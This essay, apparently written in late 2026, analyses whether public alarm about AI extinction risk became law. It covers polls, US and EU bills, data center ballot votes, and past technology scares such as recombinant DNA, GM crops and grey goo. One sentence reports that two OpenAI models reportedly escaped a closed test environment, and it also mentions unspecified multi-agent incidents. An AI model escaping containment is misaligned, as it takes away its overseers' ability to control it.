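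Such a process may start almost by accident. A post can spread because an influential account shared it early or because X's software happened to promote it. Lichtenberg also notes that a cascade can make agreement seem wider than it is, but the polls suggest that much of the agreement in September may already have existed. Many Americans had told pollsters for years that AI might end the human race, and the alarm gave them an occasion to talk about it.

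Time might help separate these explanations. If people were worried mainly because they kept hearing the warning, their worry should fade when the coverage does, unless new incidents revive it. Britain had a small test of this kind in 2023. As the government hosted an international summit on AI safety, amid a great deal of apocalyptic news, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that only 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up. Half thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. The figures were essentially unchanged from earlier that year.

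The latest national poll appears to be from 9–13 October, when Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post. In that poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Pollsters do not seem to have published a national survey from November, so there is no follow-up yet on the American alarm.

### Incidents, jobs and data centers

A clear rise between the summer and late September would not prove that scare coverage caused it, because other things had been turning Americans against AI. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment before the employees' letter in July, and anyone who became more afraid after reading about that was responding to the event as well as the coverage. Still, most people in Engagious's focus groups that August had never heard of the Hugging Face hack, so the summer's incidents may have frightened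 few voters until Coxon's warning led reporters to mention them again.

Fear for jobs had been growing for longer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). In May, Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected fewer jobs, and that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, back to about its 2023 level. The fears can be hard to separate even in one person. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and then talked about the robots in *The Terminator*.

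Opposition to data centers had also hardened before Coxon's warning. Lichtenberg cites three organisations that all date the shift to February and March 2026, when opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of people said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. This opposition may have made people more willing to believe the worst about AI companies, and so helped the warning spread. It also makes polls on the pace of AI development harder to interpret, because people who want AI to slow down over electricity bills give the same answer as people who fear extinction.

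## Whether public alarm about AI becomes law

Politicians responded quickly to both recent waves of alarm about AI, in 2023 and in September 2026. By early December 2026, neither wave had produced an American or European law that banned or paused AI research. American voters did restrict the AI industry that autumn by voting against data centers, but most of the reasons they gave had little to do with the Singularity.

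### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The pause letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading laboratory did, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July.

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May was easier to accept. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement proposed no restrictions, so a politician could agree with it without committing to any specific action.

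Many politicians agreed. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September. In the US Senate, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, who had led a hearing with Sam Altman in May, proposed an authority to license advanced AI. In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. They promised to cooperate but accepted no binding limits. A few days earlier, President Biden had ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

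The pause letter had a clearer influence in Brussels. A few weeks after it appeared, 12 members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they shared some of its concerns and wanted rules for very powerful AI. The final Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. But European governments had started adding general-purpose AI to the draft before the letter, and they would probably have had to address it anyway because of ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models late in 2023, partly to protect European start-ups. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but legislators writing it at the height of the first alarm also exempted systems developed solely for scientific research.

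American legislators mostly wrote bills about particular uses of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites counts of 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, and 14 of them became law that year. These laws covered matters such as AI in policing, profiling, and faked video in political advertisements.

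### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came closest to turning the fear of catastrophe into a strict law with SB 1047, the bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. Before training a very expensive model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The bill would not have required official approval of the model, but the threat of legal action might have had a similar effect.

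Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

A year later, and 30 months after the pause letter, he signed a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The law does not ban or pause AI development, require approval for it or limit it indirectly, so companies may still train and release whatever they like.

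In December 2025 Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that New York's governor was trying to weaken the state's RAISE Act to make it more like California's SB 53.

Opponents of regulation also had trouble getting laws passed. In the summer of 2025, the Republican senator Ted Cruz tried to pass a multi-year ban on state AI regulation. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* says Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with him and abandoned it less than 24 hours later, which killed the plan. After SB 53 became law, a software industry association said Congress should now create "a unified, national framework", according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, but Congress did not create one. Congress passed little of what the industry wanted, so its failure to restrict AI after 2023 is only weak evidence that it was ignoring frightened voters.

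### What moves officials

Local officials became more willing to regulate AI during the first wave. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with an increase from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

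All the officials in the second survey answered after the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter, and some may also have answered after the extinction statement, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT. The policies they liked best were also modest. Eighty per cent favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76% retraining for workers, and 72% rules to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

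*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, gives better evidence of what gets legislators' attention. The researchers worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some received a story and others received expert information, and the researchers recorded who followed the links. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, even on such a technical subject.

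This supports part of the case against scare coverage, since a legislator who responds to stories may respond to an alarming one. It also supports Goode's argument that people need a story before they will think about the details. But the experiment did not test warnings of extinction, and clicking on a link does not show how a legislator will vote.

Officials may also regulate AI in ways they do not foresee. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 57% of officials thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% did not feel informed enough to make them. Three years later, local governments like theirs were deciding where AI companies could build.

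### Congress after Coxon's post

Other politicians besides Cruz voiced alarm within about two days of Coxon's post on 8 September 2026. Lichtenberg reports that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Cruz had tried to block state regulation a year earlier, so his reaction is some evidence that alarm can change what a politician is willing to say.

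Bills followed within days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the next week. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. Three years after their licensing proposal, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But senators told reporters that none of these bills was advancing, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

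Advocacy groups asked for less than Sanders did. On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). They did not ask for a pause or a ban, although the Future of Life Institute had called for both before. Even at the peak of the alarm, they based their demands on events as well as warnings, citing "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers.

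By early December three more detailed proposals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would control:

- Under Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would check models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.
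- Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them even internally. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other inputs it puts into developing them.

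Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act would clearly apply to research itself. Hashim and colleagues think regulators could use it to ban fully automated AI research, which Good's intelligence explosion depends on. That makes it the most relevant bill for people who fear a ban on research, and the closest to what people who fear the Singularity want.

The alarm did not create all this legislation. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) covered the original bill in July, when it had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, though none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bills became tougher after September. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".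 But the revised FRONTIER Act had lost Obernolte's formal support, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer. Stronger bills may therefore be harder to pass.

### A request for a court to stop development

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders, who have said the technology could threaten humanity.

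If the plaintiffs won, a judge would impose the kind of halt that legislators have declined to vote for. The suit also shows how warnings of extinction can hurt the companies. Executives who make them may impress investors, as Serazio argues, but they also give evidence to people who want to stop their work.

The table sorts the main proposals from both waves by the kind of restriction and by the stage of AI work they would affect.

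| Measure | Kind of restriction | Stage affected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Pause | Training | No laboratory or government adopted it |
| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses; duties for powerful models | Release and use | Law |
| SB 1047 | Safety conditions and liability, close to an approval rule | Training and release | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53 | None of the four; disclosure | Mainly release | Law since 2025 |
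| Revised FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, with a power to block models | Mainly release | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Approval rule | Release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Approval rule, with possible limits on the pace of progress | Research, training, internal use and release | Discussion draft |
| Sanders's proposals | Pause, and a ban on superintelligence | Research and training | Not law |
| Lawsuit of November 2026 | Halt by court order | Research and training | No ruling reported |
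| Local data center measures | Indirect limit | Training and use, through land, power and water | Voters approved 27 |

Most measures that became law are at the mild end of this list or restrict particular uses. The exceptions are the data center measures, some of which are outright bans.

### The White House acts without a law

The Trump administration had begun to change its position before Coxon wrote. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that by May 2026 powerful new models had made AI safety and cybersecurity much more visible in Washington, and that American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing. In June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026) calls this a drastic change in *Trump’s new AI executive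 order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

After the September alarm, the administration still preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September, technology executives signed an agreement that Leong (2026) calls a voluntary framework for self-regulation in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name applies to all AI, including systems nowhere near superintelligence in the usual sense.

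A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December the force had told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval rule would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

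If they are right, the federal government had moved close to an approval rule while its leaders were still speaking against regulation. Public alarm may have sped this up, but the June order suggests that worry about the models' hacking abilities started it. An informal arrangement is easier to change than a law. A president can drop it if the companies complain, or use it to favour one company over another, and the public has less chance to see how officials decide.

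### What voters restricted

The clearest restrictions of 2026 came from local elections. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures about data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40. In the final count, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) had written in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that more than 30 restrictions had passed.

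Of the 27 measures, Williams (2026) reports in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* that five were full bans, 12 were partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. Some ballot questions were only advisory. In Alhambra, California, about 82% voted for a full ban. In Grove City, Ohio, voters gave themselves the right to approve large projects, such as those that need at least 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

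The number of bans is uncertain. Williams counts three full bans in Ohio, while *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns with outright bans and four more that banned only sites using over 25 megawatts.

People had practical reasons for opposing data centers. According to Trapnell, voters worried about water, electricity, noise, land use and pressure on local utilities. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) adds pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years.

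The timing also makes it unlikely that Coxon's warning caused the revolt. Opinion had turned against data centers in February and March. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Lichtenberg. Over the summer, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict data centers after welcoming them.

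The voting pattern also suggests that fear of AI ending humanity did not drive the restrictions. By September liberals were much more worried about this than conservatives, so if that fear had driven the votes, Democratic areas should have supported restrictions more strongly than Republican ones. But Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in a Newsweek webinar that he saw little difference between the parties in the places that passed them. Electricity bills could concern voters of both parties. This evidence is not conclusive, because only a few dozen places had such measures, and those places had chosen to hold a vote.

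### A backlash by another route

The data center votes resemble the backlash that critics of scare coverage predicted. Angry voters imposed blunt restrictions, some of them permanent, on something AI research needs. A ban on data centers affects medical researchers as much as companies racing to build superintelligence, along with online services that have nothing to do with AI. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity, according to Hashim. That forecast concerned what states might do next, not what the local votes had already stopped.

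But the vote had a different cause from the one the critics described. Homeowners can object to a noisy building and higher electricity bills without believing in the Singularity, and calmer reporting about superintelligence would not have changed the vote. Cheaper power for the neighbours might do more to prevent harmful restrictions than a campaign against alarmist headlines.

General unease about AI probably played some part. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told the same webinar that people in his focus groups called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some worried that the buildings would be used for surveillance. When he explained that data centers supported Netflix and satellite navigation, people replied that those already worked fine. Persily thought executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had added to the anxiety, though he said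 it would be wrong to call complaints about power and water irrational. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the rapid expansion of AI among voters' concerns, along with electricity costs and local control.

Nobody has measured how much each concern contributed. A researcher could compare similar local votes from before and after 8 September, or ask voters leaving the polls whether they would have supported a data center that didn't raise anyone's bills. If most still said no, fear of AI itself would be a more likely explanation.

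### How much AI counted in the midterms

The same election gave Democrats control of Congress, and commentators disagreed about whether AI had helped them. Hashim thought AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Buchanan said AI came last, at 1%, in his firm's poll about what drove people's votes. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centers helped shape important races, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

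The 1% and 56% figures are less contradictory than they look because Buchanan reported how many people put AI first, while NBC's voters could call several issues major. NBC also asked about AI and data centers together, so a person worried about electricity prices could call the issue major. AI was probably the main concern of very few voters and one of several concerns for many. This fits the earlier poll, in which only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

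Politicians can act on AI without proof that the issue decides elections. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Their campaigns must have thought the subject would win votes. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, believed that Abbott and Shapiro had become more sceptical of data centers because they sensed public resistance, though he had not seen their private polls. Abbott lost his election and Shapiro won, so changing position did not guarantee success.

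Mamo also said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" to do with AI, but felt that the world was moving too fast and slipping out of their control. Politicians can respond to this mood in many ways. Mamo opposed a national ban on building data centers because some parts of the country want the investment.

### Money, China and the president

The AI industry spent heavily to prevent restrictions. Leading the Future, the political fund that Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped form, announced about $100 million in funding at its launch. By June 2026 it had supported candidates in nearly 30 races, with mixed results, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In November it lost in South Carolina, which Hashim says was the only competitive race it had entered.

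According to Gage's figures for the midterms, groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million independently of the candidates, and groups that want AI safety rules or oppose the technology companies spent $44.4 million. Two of the groups in the second camp tried to defeat a total of 11 candidates, all of whom lost. The election went so heavily one way that some of them would probably have lost anyway, so their defeats don't show that the money worked. But a legislator voting on an AI bill now has reason to fear that either side will spend against them.

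The companies also try to shape bills directly. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to block than before. The draft came a month after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown, which fits the pattern that critics of regulatory capture expect.

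Rivalry with China also makes it harder to turn public alarm into law. According to Gage, the backers of Leading the Future argue that regulation helps China and protects established companies from competition. Members of Congress who fear both superintelligence and China may settle for testing requirements, which slow American companies less than a pause would. The backers' argument seems to have had little effect on local voters, who were deciding about a site near their homes.

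Trump opposes slowing AI, and a bill normally needs his signature. Hashim nevertheless predicted that Congress would pass a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, and thought the election defeat might make Trump more willing to sign it. When he wrote, Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need. The three months between Coxon's post and the December bills are too short to judge whether the second wave will lead to a law, since California took 30 months to pass SB 53. If the SAFE AI Act passed early in 2027, the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect until the second half of 2028.

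## When scares about other technologies led to restrictions

Past scares about technologies have differed in whether they led to restrictions and how long those lasted. In the 1970s American biologists worked under strict rules on recombinant DNA, which the government relaxed within a few years. In the late 1990s European governments stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops, and GM food has never become common in European shops. Nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules, was the subject of a doomsday story in 2003, but no general ban followed.

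### Recombinant DNA

Biologists who work with recombinant DNA usually put the spliced genes into bacteria, which copy them as they multiply. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg stopped the work.

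In 1973 biologists at a conference on DNA and related molecules decided to make such worries public, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate. Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science and Nature in July 1974. According to *Trust in Science*, they asked researchers to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Researchers complied, although no law required it. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, ranked experiments by risk and agreed that most could go ahead with precautions to match the risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, used this ranking to write guidelines for the scientists it funded.

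The scientists had proposed rules before the public asked for any, which at first made people more suspicious. *Narratives for Nanotech* (Toumey, 2005) quotes a 1977 account in which people reasoned that if scientists were banning some of the research, all of it must be extremely dangerous. Critics also objected that the people who wrote the rules at Asilomar were committed to the research, and that nobody there represented laboratory workers, public health or the environment.

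Some of the warnings were as alarming as anything people now write about AI. The activist Jeremy Rifkin wrote in 1977 that an escaped organism could kill hundreds of millions of people, and others imagined an "Armageddon virus". Other warnings had more evidence. The biologist Jonathan King pointed out that workers at the US Army's biological warfare laboratory, which had the best containment in the country, had caught more than 400 serious infections in 20 years. The fear predated the 1974 letter. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the term "genetic engineering" already sounded so sinister in 1973 that a medical magazine ran an article promising "No Brave New World".

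### The fight in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The strongest public reaction came in Cambridge, home of Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In June 1976 a newspaper article alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, to Harvard's plan for a laboratory for riskier experiments, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, called a public hearing for 23 June. A transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows that he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations. He also warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", according to the local news site Cambridge Day.

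Vellucci wanted a two-year halt. In July the city council voted for a three-month halt, which it later extended by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Local critics had also organised, and Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) describes "overflow audiences" at two hearings. In this case, frightening publicity led to a restriction on research within weeks.

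The council then handed the question to a board of residents, none of whom had experience of biological research. The members included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council adopted their proposals in February 1977, about seven months after it had halted the work. At the same meeting, it rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

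The new law, Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology*, was stricter than the national guidelines in some ways. For example, it required laboratories to put technicians as well as scientists on their safety committees, and to train everyone who did the work. Cambridge Day counted eight other cities and two states that also passed laws on DNA research.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, but biologists lobbied hard against them and none became law. Meanwhile, researchers gained experience without causing an epidemic and found that bacteria exchange genes in nature more often than they had thought. In December 1978 the NIH relaxed its guidelines, ending the strictest national rules after about two and a half years. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the NIH also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have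 to justify them.

The early alarm in Cambridge did not lead to a lasting ban. The Cambridge committee still exists, and 130 biotechnology companies hold its permits. Its current chair, Sam Lipson, thinks the clear local rules helped attract them. But he has a reason to think well of his own committee, and companies also had a reason to come because Harvard and MIT were there.

### Britain's newspapers and modified food

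British newspapers eventually turned hostile to GM food, but *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament, found that coverage of biotechnology had been fairly positive until 1996. Two supermarket chains were selling a GM tomato paste, and shoppers accepted it.

Two events changed the situation that year. In March the government announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease. In the autumn American soya began to arrive in Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed together. Until then shoppers could choose whether to buy a few labelled GM products, but they would soon be eating GM ingredients without knowing it. Environmental groups, consumer organisations and organic farmers began to campaign together.

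Arpad Pusztai, a scientist, set off the largest wave of coverage when he said on television in August 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats' immune systems. He had not published the work, and his institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 The Guardian printed a letter from about 20 scientists who supported him. GM food was the main story in the British media for more than a week afterwards. That June the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed Pusztai's experiments and judged them flawed.

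Durant and Lindsey found that the tone of GM food coverage depended less on whether a newspaper was a tabloid than on whether it was running a campaign. The Express told its readers "Mutant crops could kill you". It was competing with the Daily Mail for readers, and each paper tried to look more opposed to GM food than the other. The Guardian wrote that "Gene crops could spell extinction for birds", while The Times covered the same subject under the headline "Wildlife risks to be investigated". Political reporters wrote about a third of the news articles, and science and technology reporters never wrote more than 15%.

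This fits the complaint that editors print frightening stories because they sell, though Durant and Lindsey doubt that editors would have campaigned without signs that readers were already worried. They note that The Sunday Times had earlier campaigned against the accepted explanation of what causes AIDS and failed to persuade people. In their view, public concern and press coverage reinforced each other, and the Guardian letter was only a trigger that some other event might have replaced.

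### Attitudes before, during and after the coverage

*The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) used data on what people thought before, during and after the wave of reporting to test a theory called the social amplification of risk. According to this theory, journalists, campaigners and others can make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on news of it, so public fear may not match the experts' estimate.

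People saw GM food as riskier when coverage increased, and as less risky when coverage died down. They also came to see it as less beneficial, but this perception did not recover. Their trust in food regulators hardly changed.

The study by Frewer and colleagues is some of the best evidence that scare coverage changes minds outside an experiment, because it did not rely on people's memories of their earlier views. It had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events in those months could also have changed opinion. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive that covered the same months, found that people combined the news with personal experience and other knowledge.

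A restriction can outlast the fear behind it, perhaps because people who have calmed down about a product but still see nothing to gain from it have little reason to ask politicians to allow it again. A technology that people want would probably recover more easily from the same amount of frightening news.

### BSE, supermarkets and trade

The newspapers' influence is hard to separate from the effect of BSE. In January 1999, before the main wave of coverage, a quarter of newspaper articles on GM food also mentioned BSE or a related subject, compared with 13% over the whole period from January to June. Durant and Lindsey take this as strong confirmation that BSE helped cause the debate. A count of mentions can't prove that by itself, because a reporter may use BSE only as a comparison. But a poll from early February found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions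 on food safety. Frewer and colleagues found that the coverage barely changed people's trust in regulators, so the distrust probably came first and made readers more willing to believe the warnings.

Figures from other countries also suggest that the British press was not the main cause of European opposition. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 history of the GM protests by a researcher who had joined protests against AI, reports that opposition rose between 1996 and 1999 from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Few people in Greece read British newspapers such as the Daily Mail, but they had their own, and *Go Mobilize* argues that hostile reporting mattered across Europe. Americans were eating GM soya in the same years with much less protest, but they had been through neither a BSE crisis nor a comparable press campaign, so the comparison can't show which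 of the two mattered more.

Supermarkets acted faster than governments. The frozen-food chain Iceland took GM ingredients out of its own products in spring 1998, nearly a year before the worst headlines, and the other large British chains followed by spring 1999. The decision was easy because ordinary soya and maize were available at a similar price, and customers would not miss the modified kind. No law required this, so it was not strictly a restriction, but it removed powerful companies as potential lobbyists against one.

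Trade interests probably mattered less, even though European politicians could restrict GM crops at little cost to their own farmers. The countries that complained about Europe's policy were the United States, Canada and Argentina, and American industry groups said it cost US exporters about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. But *Go Mobilize* finds no sign of an alliance between environmentalists and protectionists, and European biotechnology companies also lost business.

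### How Europe stopped approving crops

European law already required official approval before anyone could sell a GM crop, so governments could stop new crops without passing a ban by preventing approvals. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel concluded that five member states, the European Commission, or both had done this through "actions/omissions", and that nobody had formally adopted the policy, according to a summary in InforMEA, a United Nations database on environmental law.

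For that reason, people disagree about its dates. The three complaining countries dated the halt from October 1998, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The panel found that it ran from June 1999 to August 2003, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. But the halt was still in force in August 2003, which was only when the WTO set up the panel. The Commission ended it in May 2004 by approving a modified sweetcorn for import. Counted from October 1998, the halt lasted about five and a half years.

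If the halt began in October 1998, the surge in British press coverage could not have started it, because the surge came four months later. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Britain was not one of the five, despite its intense press coverage. Tony Blair's government rejected calls for a moratorium, though it reformed its advisory committees and later agreed with the industry to delay commercial planting until farm trials were finished.

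The EU resumed approvals in 2004, but shops still sold little GM food. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and told it to follow its own procedures. Four years later, modified products were still hard to find, according to Lieberman and Zito's *Contested Frames*. In 2015 the EU allowed member governments to ban the growing of approved GM crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

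The halt covered sales and planting and left laboratory research legal, but field research declined too. *Go Mobilize* reports that field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Protesters had destroyed some of the crops, and one British trial needed an extra £180,000 for security. Companies also had less reason to test plants they could not sell.

More careful reporting of the safety evidence might not have prevented the restrictions on GM crops. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed people who had shaped British policy on these crops before 1999. The government's expert committee judged whether each crop was likely to cause direct harm. Its former chair said it could approve one insect-resistant crop because the effect on birds would be small, but had no way to consider what would happen if every farmer grew such crops. Nor could it consider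 whether a few companies should control the food supply, or whether shoppers would still have a choice. Kearnes and colleagues argue that people with these worries ended up debating safety because officials would not discuss anything else.

### Grey goo

In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one such machine and all its copies each took 1,000 seconds to make another, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. In less than two days, if the raw materials lasted, the machines would weigh more than the Earth. Drexler called this danger "grey goo", and later said he wished he had never used the term.

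The argument resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that the copies don't need to be smarter than the original. The weak point is the first step, building such a machine. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in Scientific American in 2001 that this was impossible.

Few people had heard of grey goo until Bill Joy discussed it in Wired in 2000, according to Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*. Joy used it to argue for relinquishing the technology, and some campaigners then called for a moratorium. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a swarm of murderous tiny robots. In spring 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology. A scientist writing in Physics World described the "banner headlines" about robots turning the planet into goo. The prince later wrote that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe in the danger.

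The most active opponent was the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had also campaigned against GM crops. In 2003 it asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its main concern was the very small particles that companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen, because scientists knew little about what those particles did inside the body. The frightening story about robots and the proposed restriction therefore concerned different dangers, though both were called nanotechnology.

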